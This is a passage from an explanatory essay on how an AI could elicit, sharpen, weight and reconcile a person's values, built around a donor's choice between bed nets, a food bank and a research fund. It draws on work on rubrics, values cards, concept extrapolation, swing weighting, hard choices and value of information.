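A rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking answers, will therefore be incomplete if someone writes it before seeing any answers. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who update a rubric as they see more student work and then regrade the earlier papers. An AI should likewise revisit the donor's early verdicts whenever the rule changes. One participant twice marked an answer as bad when they didn't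 believe it was, to be consistent with earlier marks. A donor who does this will teach the AI a rule they no longer accept.

Drift doesn't always improve a criterion, though. The two people who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised the rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. A donor who has looked at several charities with poor evidence might start to call the best of them strong. To guard against this, the AI can keep the earlier wording, show the donor both versions, and ask them to apply each to a charity they haven't seen before.

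Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the particular answers they saw. They compare this to the way new court cases keep refining the law. Their study had nine participants, one main task and at most 40 minutes per person, so it can't show how long drift lasts. A donor comparing three charities will also meet far fewer unexpected cases than a developer whose model answers thousands of people.

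### Rubrics written with a model's help

AI developers now use rubrics to train and test language models, and models write most of these rubrics. Recent results support making criteria specific to each case. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics written by people were almost useless for predicting which of two research reports a reader would prefer. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question predicted this substantially better.

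Models can also revise a rubric as they go, which is a deliberate, automated form of criteria drift. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria when a comparison exposes a new weakness. The added criteria included a requirement for relevant evidence and a penalty for needless detail.

A rubric that reads well may still not match what people want. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics written by an unaided model shared little wording with human ones and were only moderately similar in meaning, though similarity improved when the model first saw rubrics for related questions. *Rubricon* (2026) refines each rubric in two rounds. Its rubrics agree with human ones 9% better than those of the strongest alternative, but it only slightly outperformed the next-best method at predicting people's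 preferences on a deliberately difficult test.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, simple model-written rubrics cut the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, from 55.6% to 42.9% on one test of judgement. In another experiment, on 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by 27% on average. Difficult comparisons probably exaggerate the problem, but the donor's choice between the food bank and the research fund is also difficult.

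People don't have to write the whole rubric themselves. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, which has a person choose the criteria, with a fully automatic tool. On product descriptions written by a model, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, while the automatic tool caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, the two caught the same share of bad ones, but EvalGen used three checks instead of five. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, so ordinary users might do less well.

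Involving the donor may have another benefit. *iRULER* (2026), which presents a tool for user-written rubrics, cites studies in which people who helped create the criteria felt more in control and used the feedback more. The AI could draft a rubric for strong evidence, but the donor should try it on a few real charities before the AI relies on it.

### Turning a conversation into a written value

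The donor would struggle to check a reward function that consists of a long chat transcript. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) condense a conversation into a short statement called a values card. They define a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, counting only those that matter to the person for their own sake.

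People usually answer questions about their values with slogans, rules or goals, so Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview them to get more specific answers. GPT-4 can ask what good thing a rule is meant to protect, or what the person paid attention to at a time when they lived by the value. If they can't think of such a time, it asks what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then checks that the things they named aren't just means to something else, and writes a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The person can edit the card until they are satisfied.

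The list separates meanings that a single word would hide. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all be labeled "honesty". One covers doubts about the speaker's own methods, another covers ways the listener might misunderstand, and the third covers whether the words feel true to the speaker.

For the donor, a card called "Evidence I can rely on" might list these points:

- comparisons between people who got help and similar people who didn't
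- experts who have nothing to gain if the charity does well
- failures that the charity reports itself

This may not be a value by Klingefjord and colleagues' test, since most donors want evidence so that their money does some good. The format is still useful because it lets the donor see that the first two points conflict over the research fund. They can then cross one out or say which takes priority.

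Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three questions to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and described what the chatbot should consider when answering. The interview produced a card for 97% of them, including people who began with a political slogan, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The median time was 15 minutes, which included comparing other people's values.

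These figures are encouraging for a short conversation, but people can feel well represented by any fluent and flattering description. Participants were also just as willing to apply cards written for a different question as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise, but it could mean that many cards are hard to disagree with. A stricter test would be to give the donor's card to someone who hasn't seen the conversation, have that person use it to rate the evidence for ten new charities, and count how often the donor agrees with the ratings.

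### Cases the old concept never covered

Even a carefully tested rule covers only the kinds of case the donor has considered. Stuart Armstrong discusses this problem in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. A concept may rest on several features that have always occurred together. Armstrong calls it model splintering when a new situation has some of these features but not others, and concept extrapolation when someone extends the concept to that situation.

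In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then sees an unsmiling person labelled "happy". A rule about faces and a rule about words both fit the earlier pictures. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the rules disagree about the new picture and propose both, instead of continuing with whichever one it learned. Agents trained on a game called CoinRun failed in this way. The coin had always been at the far right during training, so they learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

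The donor may face the same kind of split with the research fund. Perhaps every charity they have judged well evidenced had both trials and expert approval. The fund is the first to have only one of the two, and the donor's past judgements fit either reading of "well evidenced" equally well.

An AI could imagine endless splits of this kind, but it needs to ask only about those that occur. Armstrong makes this point with pictures of two zeros, one above the other. A person sees two features, while a computer could use any of the hundreds of curves that make up the digits. Further pictures, even without labels, show which parts vary separately. In the same way, the charities under consideration can show which parts of "strong evidence" vary separately. If every charity with a trial also publishes its data, the AI doesn't need to ask about published data until it finds a charity that has a trial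 but doesn't publish.

Some ways of extending a concept fit a person's past behaviour but aren't worth considering. Daniel Filan, interviewing Armstrong, imagines a person who behaves like everyone else and wants a high bank balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, then wants a low one. Armstrong would ignore such a possibility unless something the person had said or done pointed to it. By default, a concept should carry over unchanged when the new feature seems irrelevant, although people must judge what is relevant.

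The AI can choose between the serious candidates by asking what the old concept was for. A donor who wants evidence because a charity once misled them may accept any judge independent of the charity. A donor who has seen too many confident predictions fail may accept only trials. The same question would help with a more unusual case, such as a charity whose only evidence is a computer simulation. The first donor would ask who built the simulation, and the second would ask whether its earlier predictions came true.

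This won't always lead to a single answer. Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of temperature led to two separate concepts, the quantity physicists measure and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. He is hopeful about moral concepts, and cites how "all men are created equal" was extended to support votes for women, which its writers did not intend. But we call that extension a success by standards it helped to create. Armstrong accepts that judging an extension depends on values that need extending themselves, and he thinks how well the method can work is an open question, to be answered mostly by experiment.

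### When several extensions fit equally well

The AI should first check whether the remaining readings lead to different recommendations. Under Profile 1, both readings of "strong evidence" put the nets first, so the AI can recommend the nets and tell the donor that the meaning of "strong evidence" is still unsettled. If the donor wants a second choice, the AI should show them both readings and what follows from each. The donor can then pick one reading, or keep "tested in trials" and "trusted by experts" as separate criteria.

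If the donor can't decide and the gift can't wait, Armstrong suggests combining the extensions conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of the values they assign, which ranks options the same way as multiplying the values. Say one option scores 1.0 under one extension and 0.1 under the other, while a second option scores 0.5 under both. The first option wins if the AI adds the scores (1.1 against 1.0) but loses if it multiplies them (0.1 against 0.25). Multiplying therefore makes the AI less likely to choose an option that scores very low under any one extension.

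For the donor's second choice under Profile 1, the food bank scores 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31 and the research fund scores 0.45 × 0.57 = 0.26, so the AI would suggest the food bank. This also limits the possible loss. The food bank would be worse by only 0.01 if the donor later settles on expert judgement, while the research fund would be worse by 0.11 if they settle on trials.

Armstrong describes this combination as a placeholder and not a complete method. One weakness is that the result depends on which extensions the AI includes. If it lists the trials reading three times in slightly different words, that reading counts three times.

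The method also fails when the extensions are directly opposed. Suppose a government endorses a charity that works in its country. On one reading of "strong evidence", the endorsement is independent confirmation. On another, it counts against the charity because it suggests that the charity avoids reporting anything that would embarrass the government. A compromise would cancel the endorsement out, which neither reading supports. The AI should leave the endorsement out of the score, tell the donor about it, and let them decide what it means for that charity.

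## Weighing criteria and handling contradictions

Once the donor's four criteria are clear enough to score, the AI needs to know how much each one counts. The donor can't sensibly rate the importance of nearness from 0 to 10 without knowing how much the charities differ in distance. Nearness could matter a great deal if one charity is down the road and another is on a different continent, but it hardly matters if they are all within ten miles.

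### Asking about swings

Swing weighting is a standard remedy from multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision analysis that deals with choices involving several criteria. The AI asks how much the donor would value moving from the worst available score to the best on each criterion.

1. The AI describes an imaginary charity with the worst score among the three candidates on every criterion.
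2. The donor may raise one criterion to the best available score. The one they would raise first gets 100 points.
3. The donor rates the other swings against that one. A swing they would value half as much gets 50.
4. The AI divides each rating by the length of the swing, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A donor with Profile 1 who answered perfectly would give these ratings.

| | Effect per dollar | Strength of evidence | Nearness | Low overhead |
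|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best scores | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Length of the swing | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Donor's rating | 100 | 47 | 67 | 13 |
| Rating divided by length | 167 | 67 | 67 | 33 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Evidence and nearness have the same weight in Profile 1, but the donor rates the swing in nearness higher because it is longer. If the AI skipped the division and used the ratings as weights, nearness would get a weight of 0.29, and the nets' lead over the food bank would shrink from 0.12 to 0.01.

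An importance rating alone is harder to use, because the AI can't tell which swing the donor had in mind. If the food bank is no longer an option, nearness ranges only from 0 to 0.2, so its swing is worth a fifth of what it was, but the donor will probably say that nearness is as important as ever. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjust their importance judgements too little when the range changes.

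Swing weighting doesn't fix the other problems with direct questions. In the road safety studies described earlier, people's apparent trade-offs depended heavily on whether they chose between programmes or filled in a missing number. The AI should therefore compare the donor's swing ratings with some actual choices.

### Which side of two sevenths

The AI can recommend a charity without knowing all four weights exactly. Let n be the weight of nearness, and keep the other three weights in the 5:2:1 proportions that both profiles share. On those three criteria the nets average 0.85 and the food bank averages 0.45, so the totals are:

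nets = 0.85(1 − n)

food bank = 0.45(1 − n) + n

The food bank overtakes the nets when n > 0.4(1 − n), or n > 2/7. The research fund never comes first. So the AI only needs to know whether the donor's n is above or below 2/7. Weights of 0.05 and 0.25, for example, both lead to a gift to the nets.

The AI might need only one question to learn which side of the dividing line a donor is on. At the line, going from the lowest nearness score to the highest is worth exactly 0.64 points of effect per dollar. The AI can therefore ask the donor to imagine two charities with equal evidence and overhead, one far away that scores 0.9 for effect and one in town that scores 0.26. If the scores are proportional to the good done, the distant charity does about three and a half times as much good with each dollar. A donor who would still choose the one in town is above the line. A donor who finds the choice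 very close is probably near the line, where a mistake matters little. At n = 0.3, for example, the food bank leads by only 0.02.

This shortcut depends on the 5:2:1 proportions. If effect, evidence and overhead counted equally, the threshold would fall to 1/7, and a donor who gave nearness a weight of 0.2 should choose the food bank. The AI therefore needs at least a rough idea of how the donor weighs the other criteria against one another.

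### How organisations set weights

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a service whose volunteers take surplus food to organisations that can use it. It has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the one in greatest need may be a long drive away. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the service should decide.

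Each person judged pairs of hypothetical recipients, and a program learned a model from those judgments. Each person also wrote scoring rules, which served as a second model. After seeing how the two models behaved, each person chose the one that represented them better. For each donation, the chosen models ranked the possible recipients, and these rankings counted as votes.

Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the process exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. Confidence is only modest evidence that the models were accurate, since people may accept any model that looks reasonable. But the AI could make a similar comparison by showing the donor the weights learned from their choices beside those from their swing ratings. If one set gives nearness a weight above 2/7 and the other a weight below it, the donor can see that they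 need to decide which side of 2/7 is right.

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) has to make similar comparisons between charities that save lives, treat disabilities and raise incomes. It uses "moral weights", which are measured against the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. A great deal of money depends on these comparisons. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

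| Outcome | GiveWell's moral weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives very rough estimates of what $10,000 can do. That amount might double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Under GiveWell's moral weights, these outcomes are worth 15, 240 and about 254 units. The last figure assumes that both children are between one and four years old, an age for which GiveWell uses a weight of 127 per child.

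Extra consumption would have to be worth about 17 times as much for cash to match malaria prevention, though the estimate for cash leaves out some of its benefits. But if a child's life were worth 6% less, correcting clubfoot would rank first. As with the donor's 2/7, the exact weight matters only when it is close to a value that would change the decision. GiveWell expects that doubling the value of consumption would lift some other income programmes above its funding threshold.

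GiveWell has changed its method of weighing outcomes several times. In 2008 it preferred to leave major value judgements to donors and looked for the best programmes under several definitions of value. Later its staff proposed weights, and by early 2019 preventing a child's death was worth 48 units and preventing an adult's was worth 85. A 2019 survey of people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya found that they valued saving lives more highly relative to income than the staff did, and young children's lives more than adults'. GiveWell then set both figures to 100, and used a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors to adjust for age.

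GiveWell says it is not satisfied with this approach, which isn't fully grounded in a clear rationale. It offers a tool that lets donors enter their own weights. An AI could show a donor what follows from GiveWell's weights, but shouldn't present those weights as the donor's own.

Some survey respondents also wouldn't make trade-offs at all. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the 2019 survey, which had 1,820 respondents, and a set of pilots in Kenya and India in 2025. In 2019, a large share of people never switched their answer in the choice tasks. Some always chose to save more lives, however much cash the alternative offered. In the pilots, giving people time to think, checking that they understood the questions and rewarding accurate answers didn't make the results more accurate or more sensitive to the amounts involved. Many respondents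 still put saving lives ahead of even large amounts of cash, and many explained this with a moral principle.

Some people who refuse every trade may have misunderstood the question, as many decision-makers at GiveWell suspected of respondents to the first survey. But if a person sincerely refuses every trade, there is no exchange rate for an AI to find. If a donor would choose the nets no matter how good or close the food bank was, the AI can follow that as a rule without making up a weight.

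### Preferences that go in a circle

Weights can only describe consistent judgements. Suppose the AI asks the donor how strongly they prefer one charity to another. The donor prefers the nets to the food bank by 2, the food bank to the research fund by 1, and the research fund to the nets by 1. If each charity had a single score, these three differences would add up to zero, but the donor's answers add up to 4.

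The least-squares method finds the scores that fit the donor's answers with the smallest sum of squared errors. When three comparisons are equally reliable, the best fit divides the error equally among them, subtracting 4/3 from each answer. The adjusted answers are consistent with a ranking.

| Comparison | Donor's answer | Explained by a ranking | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets over food bank | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
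| Food bank over research fund | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| Research fund over nets | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| Sum of squares | 6 | 2/3 | 16/3 |

Scores of 1/3 for the nets, 0 for the research fund and −1/3 for the food bank produce the differences in the middle column. An AI that looked only at these scores would recommend the nets. But 89% of the squared strength of the donor's preferences (16/3 out of 6) is circular, and the ranking contradicts two of the donor's three answers by putting the nets above the research fund and the research fund above the food bank.

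Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2011) developed this way of separating a ranking from the circular remainder into a general method called HodgeRank, which also works for longer lists with missing comparisons.

A little circularity is usually harmless. If the donor had instead preferred the nets to the research fund by 1, the strengths still wouldn't add up, because the donor's other two preferences, of 2 and 1, imply a lead of 3. But only 22% of the squared strength would be circular, and the fitted ranking would agree with all three answers. There is no natural cut-off between 22% and 89%, and people's ratings of strength aren't very reliable, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students showed.

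When most of the strength is circular, the AI should ask the donor for the reason behind each answer. They might say that the nets do more good than the food bank, that the food bank is nearer than the research fund, and that the research fund has lower overhead than the nets. These statements are all true, and the criteria are all the donor's own. The contradiction comes from using a different criterion for each comparison.

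The AI can then ask whether a small difference in overhead should decide between the research fund and the nets. If the donor says no and reverses their earlier answer with the same strength, the result is the 22% case, in which the nets rank first. If the donor stands by all three answers after seeing how they conflict, no set of weights can represent those answers, and the AI shouldn't pretend that the least-squares scores do.

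### Keeping more than one utility function

An AI can leave some pairs of options unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that a set of utility functions (reward functions) can describe a person who can't compare every pair of options but otherwise meets the standard conditions for rational preferences between gambles. The person ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does.

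Suppose the AI has narrowed the donor's weight for nearness to between the 0.2 of Profile 1 and the 0.4 of Profile 2. It compares the charities under every weight in that range. The nets and the food bank always rank above the research fund, so the AI can rule the fund out. Which of those two ranks first depends on the weight, so the AI tells the donor that it can't rank them. The donor then chooses between two charities instead of three, and knows that the choice depends on how much nearness matters to them.

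A range represents a vague weight much better than an average of 0.3, which would put the food bank first by 0.02 and hide the disagreement. But the AI has to choose the range carefully. If it allowed every weight from 0 to 1, the order of every pair would change somewhere in the range, and the AI could no longer rule out even the research fund.

A set of functions is also less useful for contradictions than for hesitation. No single function fits the donor's circular preferences. The AI could drop each answer in turn and keep a function for each of the three resulting rankings, but no two options would appear in the same order in all three. It would still have to ask the donor which answer to give up.

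An incomplete ranking can also lead to a bad series of choices. Suppose the donor has pledged money to the improved food bank with the cheaper supplier. The AI offers to switch the pledge to the nets, and the donor agrees, since neither ranks above the other. Later the AI offers to switch from the nets to the original food bank, and the donor agrees for the same reason. The pledge now goes to a food bank that is clearly worse than the one the donor started with. The AI can prevent this by keeping track of the options the donor has given up and never offering an option worse than one of those.

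### Armstrong's plan for a single utility function

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong set out a more complete approach, a research programme for turning one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function. He said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that he wants a utility function because it keeps the goal stable over time, not for its own sake. He also thinks that people without one lose value needlessly, much as the donor does in the example above.

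The programme starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes, within their own mental picture of the world, between situations that differ in one respect. An example is "I would rather help my own town than somewhere far away." Armstrong openly assumes that these comparisons count as the person's preferences. This assumption avoids the problem raised by his own proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because it draws on how someone thinks as well as what they do.

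The AI would combine the partial preferences in roughly this order:

1. It identifies the person's partial preferences and how strongly they hold each one. Where they have no relevant thought in mind, it asks a short, ordinary question, because a long or strange one might create a preference that wasn't there.
2. It groups similar preferences and extends each group to new situations. A fear of one dark alley might become a general wish to avoid violence.
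3. It puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights, so that compromises emerge from the sum.
4. It does the same with the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, and uses the result to raise or lower the weights from step 3.
5. If the person has strong views about the method itself, such as a wish to give simple principles extra weight, the AI changes the method to suit them.

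Armstrong's method removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes. Some of the rest concern the kind of person someone wants to be, and he suggests combining these with a smoothed version of the minimum instead of adding them, so that doing well on one doesn't make up for failing badly on another. If the donor regarded all four criteria this way, a plain minimum would score the food bank at 0.3, the research fund at 0.2 and the nets at 0. The nets would come last because of their zero for nearness, however much good they did.

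The donor would do little under this programme except answer short questions. Suppose their partial preferences imply a weight of 0.3 for nearness, which puts the food bank just ahead of the nets, but they also wish they were less swayed by distance. If this meta-preference cuts the weight of nearness by 5%, the food bank still ranks first after the AI rescales the weights, but a 10% cut puts the nets first. The donor has no obvious way to tell which figure is right.

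Armstrong accepts that his method involves some arbitrary choices. He wants an adequate result rather than a perfect one, and hopes that any reasonable version of the method would avoid disaster. This aim is sensible for an AI with a great deal of power over someone's future. It doesn't help this donor much, because the nets and the food bank are both adequate and the choice between them depends on the method's arbitrary details.

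### Objections to the plan

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, who is sympathetic to the programme, thinks it specifies too much by hand. He compares it to early image recognition, in which researchers designed features that people could understand, but much larger models that learned their own features performed better. He would rather work out how a large model could learn to describe people as they describe one another, and leave many of the intermediate steps to the model. One reader replied that people might be unable to inspect such a model, which would make it harder for them to accept its conclusions. Armstrong expects people to resist values that a machine announces to them, and suggests involving them in constructing those values.

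Steiner also distrusts meta-preferences. People often state rules for reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI followed them literally. A donor who says "feelings should never count" may not have noticed that their concern for suffering is partly a feeling.

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, doubts that an AI could carry out step 2 with ordinary machine learning. He values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to apply that value to every physical system that might be conscious. People extend such ideas by doing philosophy, and nobody knows how to teach an AI to do that well. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to an earlier stage, in which the AI learns what a person's concepts refer to, but agreed that machine learning isn't yet good enough. The donor faces an everyday version of this problem with the research fund, because "helping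 people" may or may not include people who haven't been born.

Dai also worries that the method takes a side in a philosophical dispute by treating a person's values as something to construct, when there might be moral truths that the person has got wrong. Many people also have terrible meta-preferences, or ones that conflict with other people's, and a powerful AI could make the results permanent. Armstrong answered that he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but thought this unlikely. Where someone's meta-preferences were bad, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences.

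This last reply seems to be a major concession, because someone has to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and the person's own preferences can't settle that without circular reasoning. The risk is small for a donor choosing between two good charities, but Dai's objection is much stronger when an AI applies the method to irreversible decisions.

### Reflective equilibrium

A less mechanical way to resolve contradictions is what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People go back and forth between their judgements about particular cases and the principles that might explain them, revising whichever they find less convincing, until the two fit together. This resembles the procedure for sharpening a vague criterion in the previous section, but here people can revise the weights, the criteria and the meta-preferences.

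The donor might begin with the principle that a life matters equally wherever it is. Nearness then seems irrelevant, so they should give to the nets charity. But the donor feels uneasy about ignoring their own town, and the AI asks why. Perhaps they only wanted to see the results of their gift. Reports from the nets charity might then satisfy them, and they could drop nearness as a criterion. Or perhaps their neighbours once helped them, and they feel they owe something in return. They could then apply the principle only to people they owe nothing, and give to the food bank.

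In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong argues that this kind of consistency is too easy to reach. Someone with very simple preferences, or none, is already in equilibrium. A process that rewards consistency will therefore push people towards simple values and discard much of what they care about. He also takes it as a bad sign if people who start with very different preferences end up with the same ones, because the process must have thrown away most of the details.

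The objection works well against an AI that searches for the simplest consistent set of values, but less well against Rawls, who wanted people to give up a considered judgement only for a reason they found more convincing. A donor who drops nearness as a criterion just to make their values consistent has not followed Rawls's method. Convergence isn't always a bad sign either, since two donors might come to agree because they learned the same facts.

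The more serious problem for the donor is that there may be more than one equilibrium. Both of the endings above are stable, and the donor's choice between them could depend on whether the AI first asked about distant lives or about their neighbours. So even if the donor resolves the contradiction through reflective equilibrium, they might have resolved it differently on another day.

### Settling the choice by commitment

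Armstrong's method and reflective equilibrium are both meant to find an answer that the donor's existing values support. Ruth Chang thinks there sometimes isn't one, because two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. She calls such cases hard choices, and argued in *Hard Choices* (2017) that recognising them changes how we should think about rationality.

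In Chang's 2025 proposal for AI, the AI recognises a hard choice and the person settles it. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* gives the example of a company that uses AI to recruit staff. When two candidates are on a par, the AI tells the hiring committee instead of choosing a winner. The committee works out which values matter most for the job, and its answer affects both this recommendation and later ones. Her team is also working on an app to help people with choices in their own lives by explaining the values at stake and drawing out a commitment that could settle the matter.

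According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang says that people facing hard choices either commit or drift. Committing means standing behind some feature of an option, which makes that option more valuable to the person. Someone who drifts chooses an option intentionally but doesn't stand behind it, and the options remain on a par.

Suppose the donor has all the facts, has resolved any contradictions and still finds that the nets and the food bank are on a par. They could commit to being a person who looks after their own town. The food bank would then be the better choice for them, and the AI could record this by raising the weight of nearness above 2/7 for future gifts. Or they could drift, giving to the food bank this time without making that commitment. The AI should then leave the weights alone and present both charities again next year.

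An AI that learned only from behaviour would see the same gift whether the donor had committed or drifted. It would count the gift as evidence that the donor already gave nearness a high weight. On Chang's view, this is wrong in both cases, because the donor who committed has only just made nearness matter that much, and the donor who drifted hasn't done so at all. On this view, the AI also can't commit on the donor's behalf, since even an accurate prediction that they would commit to their town doesn't mean they have done so.

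In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that random selection is never permissible in a hard choice. She thinks it is always permissible, as far as the options themselves are concerned, when people are uncertain, when options can't be compared or when a concept is vague. Her view of hard choices seems right for deciding where to place a foster child, but it's less convincing for choosing between two good charities, because a donor who tossed a coin wouldn't obviously wrong anyone. A coin toss also isn't always reasonable under uncertainty, because the donor might be able to look up the missing fact.

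Her argument against forcing a ranking is stronger. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, she warns that people who let AI settle their hard choices could become the people the AI wants instead of fuller versions of themselves. If arbitrary details of an AI make it score the nets 0.01 higher for every undecided donor, it will send all their money to the nets, and each donor may believe the ranking reflects their own values.

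In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that the design of agents that optimise several objectives at once prevents them from identifying options that have no common measure. Such methods typically look for options that no other option beats on every objective. All three of the donor's charities pass that test, including the research fund, which ranks last under both profiles, so passing it doesn't show whether a choice is hard. Wang also argues that asking a human is not enough in many settings, though an AI can easily ask one donor about one gift.

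Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) defend Chang's view that very different goods can be compared, but think parity would be especially difficult for robots because it isn't transitive. The nets can be on a par with both the original food bank and the improved one, even though the two food banks are not on a par with each other. An AI therefore can't sort options like these into tiers. A set of utility functions can reproduce this pattern, so an AI could reasonably use such a set to flag possible hard choices even if Chang's account of them is wrong.

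But, like the small-improvement test, the flag would also appear for a donor who only lacks information. A donor who commits to their town before learning that the food bank is about to close has settled the wrong question. The donor should therefore commit only after the AI has supplied the facts and asked about contradictions, and should be free to withdraw the commitment later.

So far, little practical evidence supports the proposal. The Oxford Faculty of Law describes the project as a one-year initiative with simplified "toy" models. The McCusker Institute's 2026 lecture notice, *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, reports that work is under way on both a system of explicit rules and one based on language models.

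For this donor, the most sensible approach is to combine parts of every method except full synthesis. The donor needs reasons to resolve the circle of preferences, so the AI should start with a short version of reflective equilibrium and ask which of the three answers the donor would give up. If that leaves the weight of nearness between 0.2 and 0.4, the AI can use a set of utility functions to rule out the research fund without claiming that either remaining option is better. The donor can then commit to the nets or the food bank, or just pick one. Armstrong's synthesis makes more sense when an AI has to make thousands of decisions for someone who can't consider each one, and even then the AI should report how close the result was.

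## Deciding when to ask and when to act

The AI has ruled out the research fund and narrowed the donor's weight for nearness to between 0.2 and 0.4. It could ask another question, or recommend a charity now and see whether the donor objects. Questions take up the donor's time, so the AI needs to estimate how much an answer would improve its recommendation.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the AI considers Profile 1 and Profile 2 equally likely. If it has to choose immediately, it can average each charity's totals under the two profiles.

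| | Total, Profile 1 | Total, Profile 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.595 |
| Food bank | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.615 |
| Research fund | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The food bank has the highest average, 0.615. If the AI first asked a question that revealed the profile for certain, it would choose the nets half the time, scoring 0.68, and the food bank the other half, scoring 0.67, for an average of 0.675. Decision theorists call the improvement, here 0.06, the value of information. The AI should ask only if this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

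For a donor with Profile 1, a benefit of 0.06 is equivalent to raising the food bank's effect per dollar from 0.3 to 0.42. That easily justifies a minute of the donor's time when $10,000 is at stake. With $10 at stake, the benefit would be a thousand times smaller, but the donor would still spend a minute.

Real answers are less reliable. At β = 10, the donor's choice between the nets and the food bank matches their profile about 80% of the time. The AI then expects a score of 0.646 if the answer favors the nets and 0.648 if it favors the food bank. The average is 0.647, so the question is worth 0.032, about half as much as it would be if the answer were perfectly reliable. If answers were right less than 57% of the time, the AI would recommend the food bank whatever the donor said, and the question would be worth nothing.

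An AI that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too early. Suppose the first answer favors the food bank. A second answer favoring the nets would only return the AI to even odds, at which it would still recommend the food bank, so one more question alone has no value. But two more answers could both favor the nets and change the recommendation, so asking two more questions is worth about 0.01.

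An overconfident AI also stops asking questions too early. If the AI takes the donor's five gifts to the food bank at face value, its odds for Profile 2 are 600 to 1 and a perfect question is worth only 0.0002. If it allows that the donor may have just followed a leaflet, the odds fall to 5 to 1 and the same question is worth 0.02, a hundred times as much. The overconfident AI therefore has no reason to ask the question that would expose its mistake.

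A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty and still be useless. For example, asking what the donor means by "strong evidence" wouldn't help, because the research fund doesn't rank first under either reading.

### Two assumptions behind the numbers

These averages treat a point as worth the same under both profiles. Suppose the AI doubled every score under Profile 1. A donor with that profile would still rank the charities in the same order, but the nets would average 0.935 and the food bank 0.895, so the AI would choose the nets. Any multiplier above 4/3 has this effect. The AI can't learn the right scale from the donor's choices, for the same reason that it can't learn β from them. Both profiles use the same ratings, and each profile's weights add up to 1. This is a sensible convention, but nothing about the donor makes it the correct one.

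The calculation also assumes that the donor already has a settled preference. A donor who has never decided how much nearness matters may still answer, and the AI would then become 80% sure of a profile that the donor didn't have before the question. The expected gain of 0.032 comes from discovering which profile is right, but here neither is. The question may still help if it leads the donor to a view they stand by, but the formula doesn't include that benefit.

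Adding a third possibility, that the donor has no settled weight and would be equally content with either charity, partly fixes this. If that possibility has a 50% chance and the two profiles split the rest equally, a perfect question is worth 0.03 instead of 0.06. The AI should also accept "I don't know" as an answer. It can then follow up with an example or an explanation, depending on the type of feature, since repeating the question would invite a guess.

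### Language models that weigh their questions

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation during a conversation. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it might ask, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. It then subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's expected benefit and asks the best question, if any is still worth asking.

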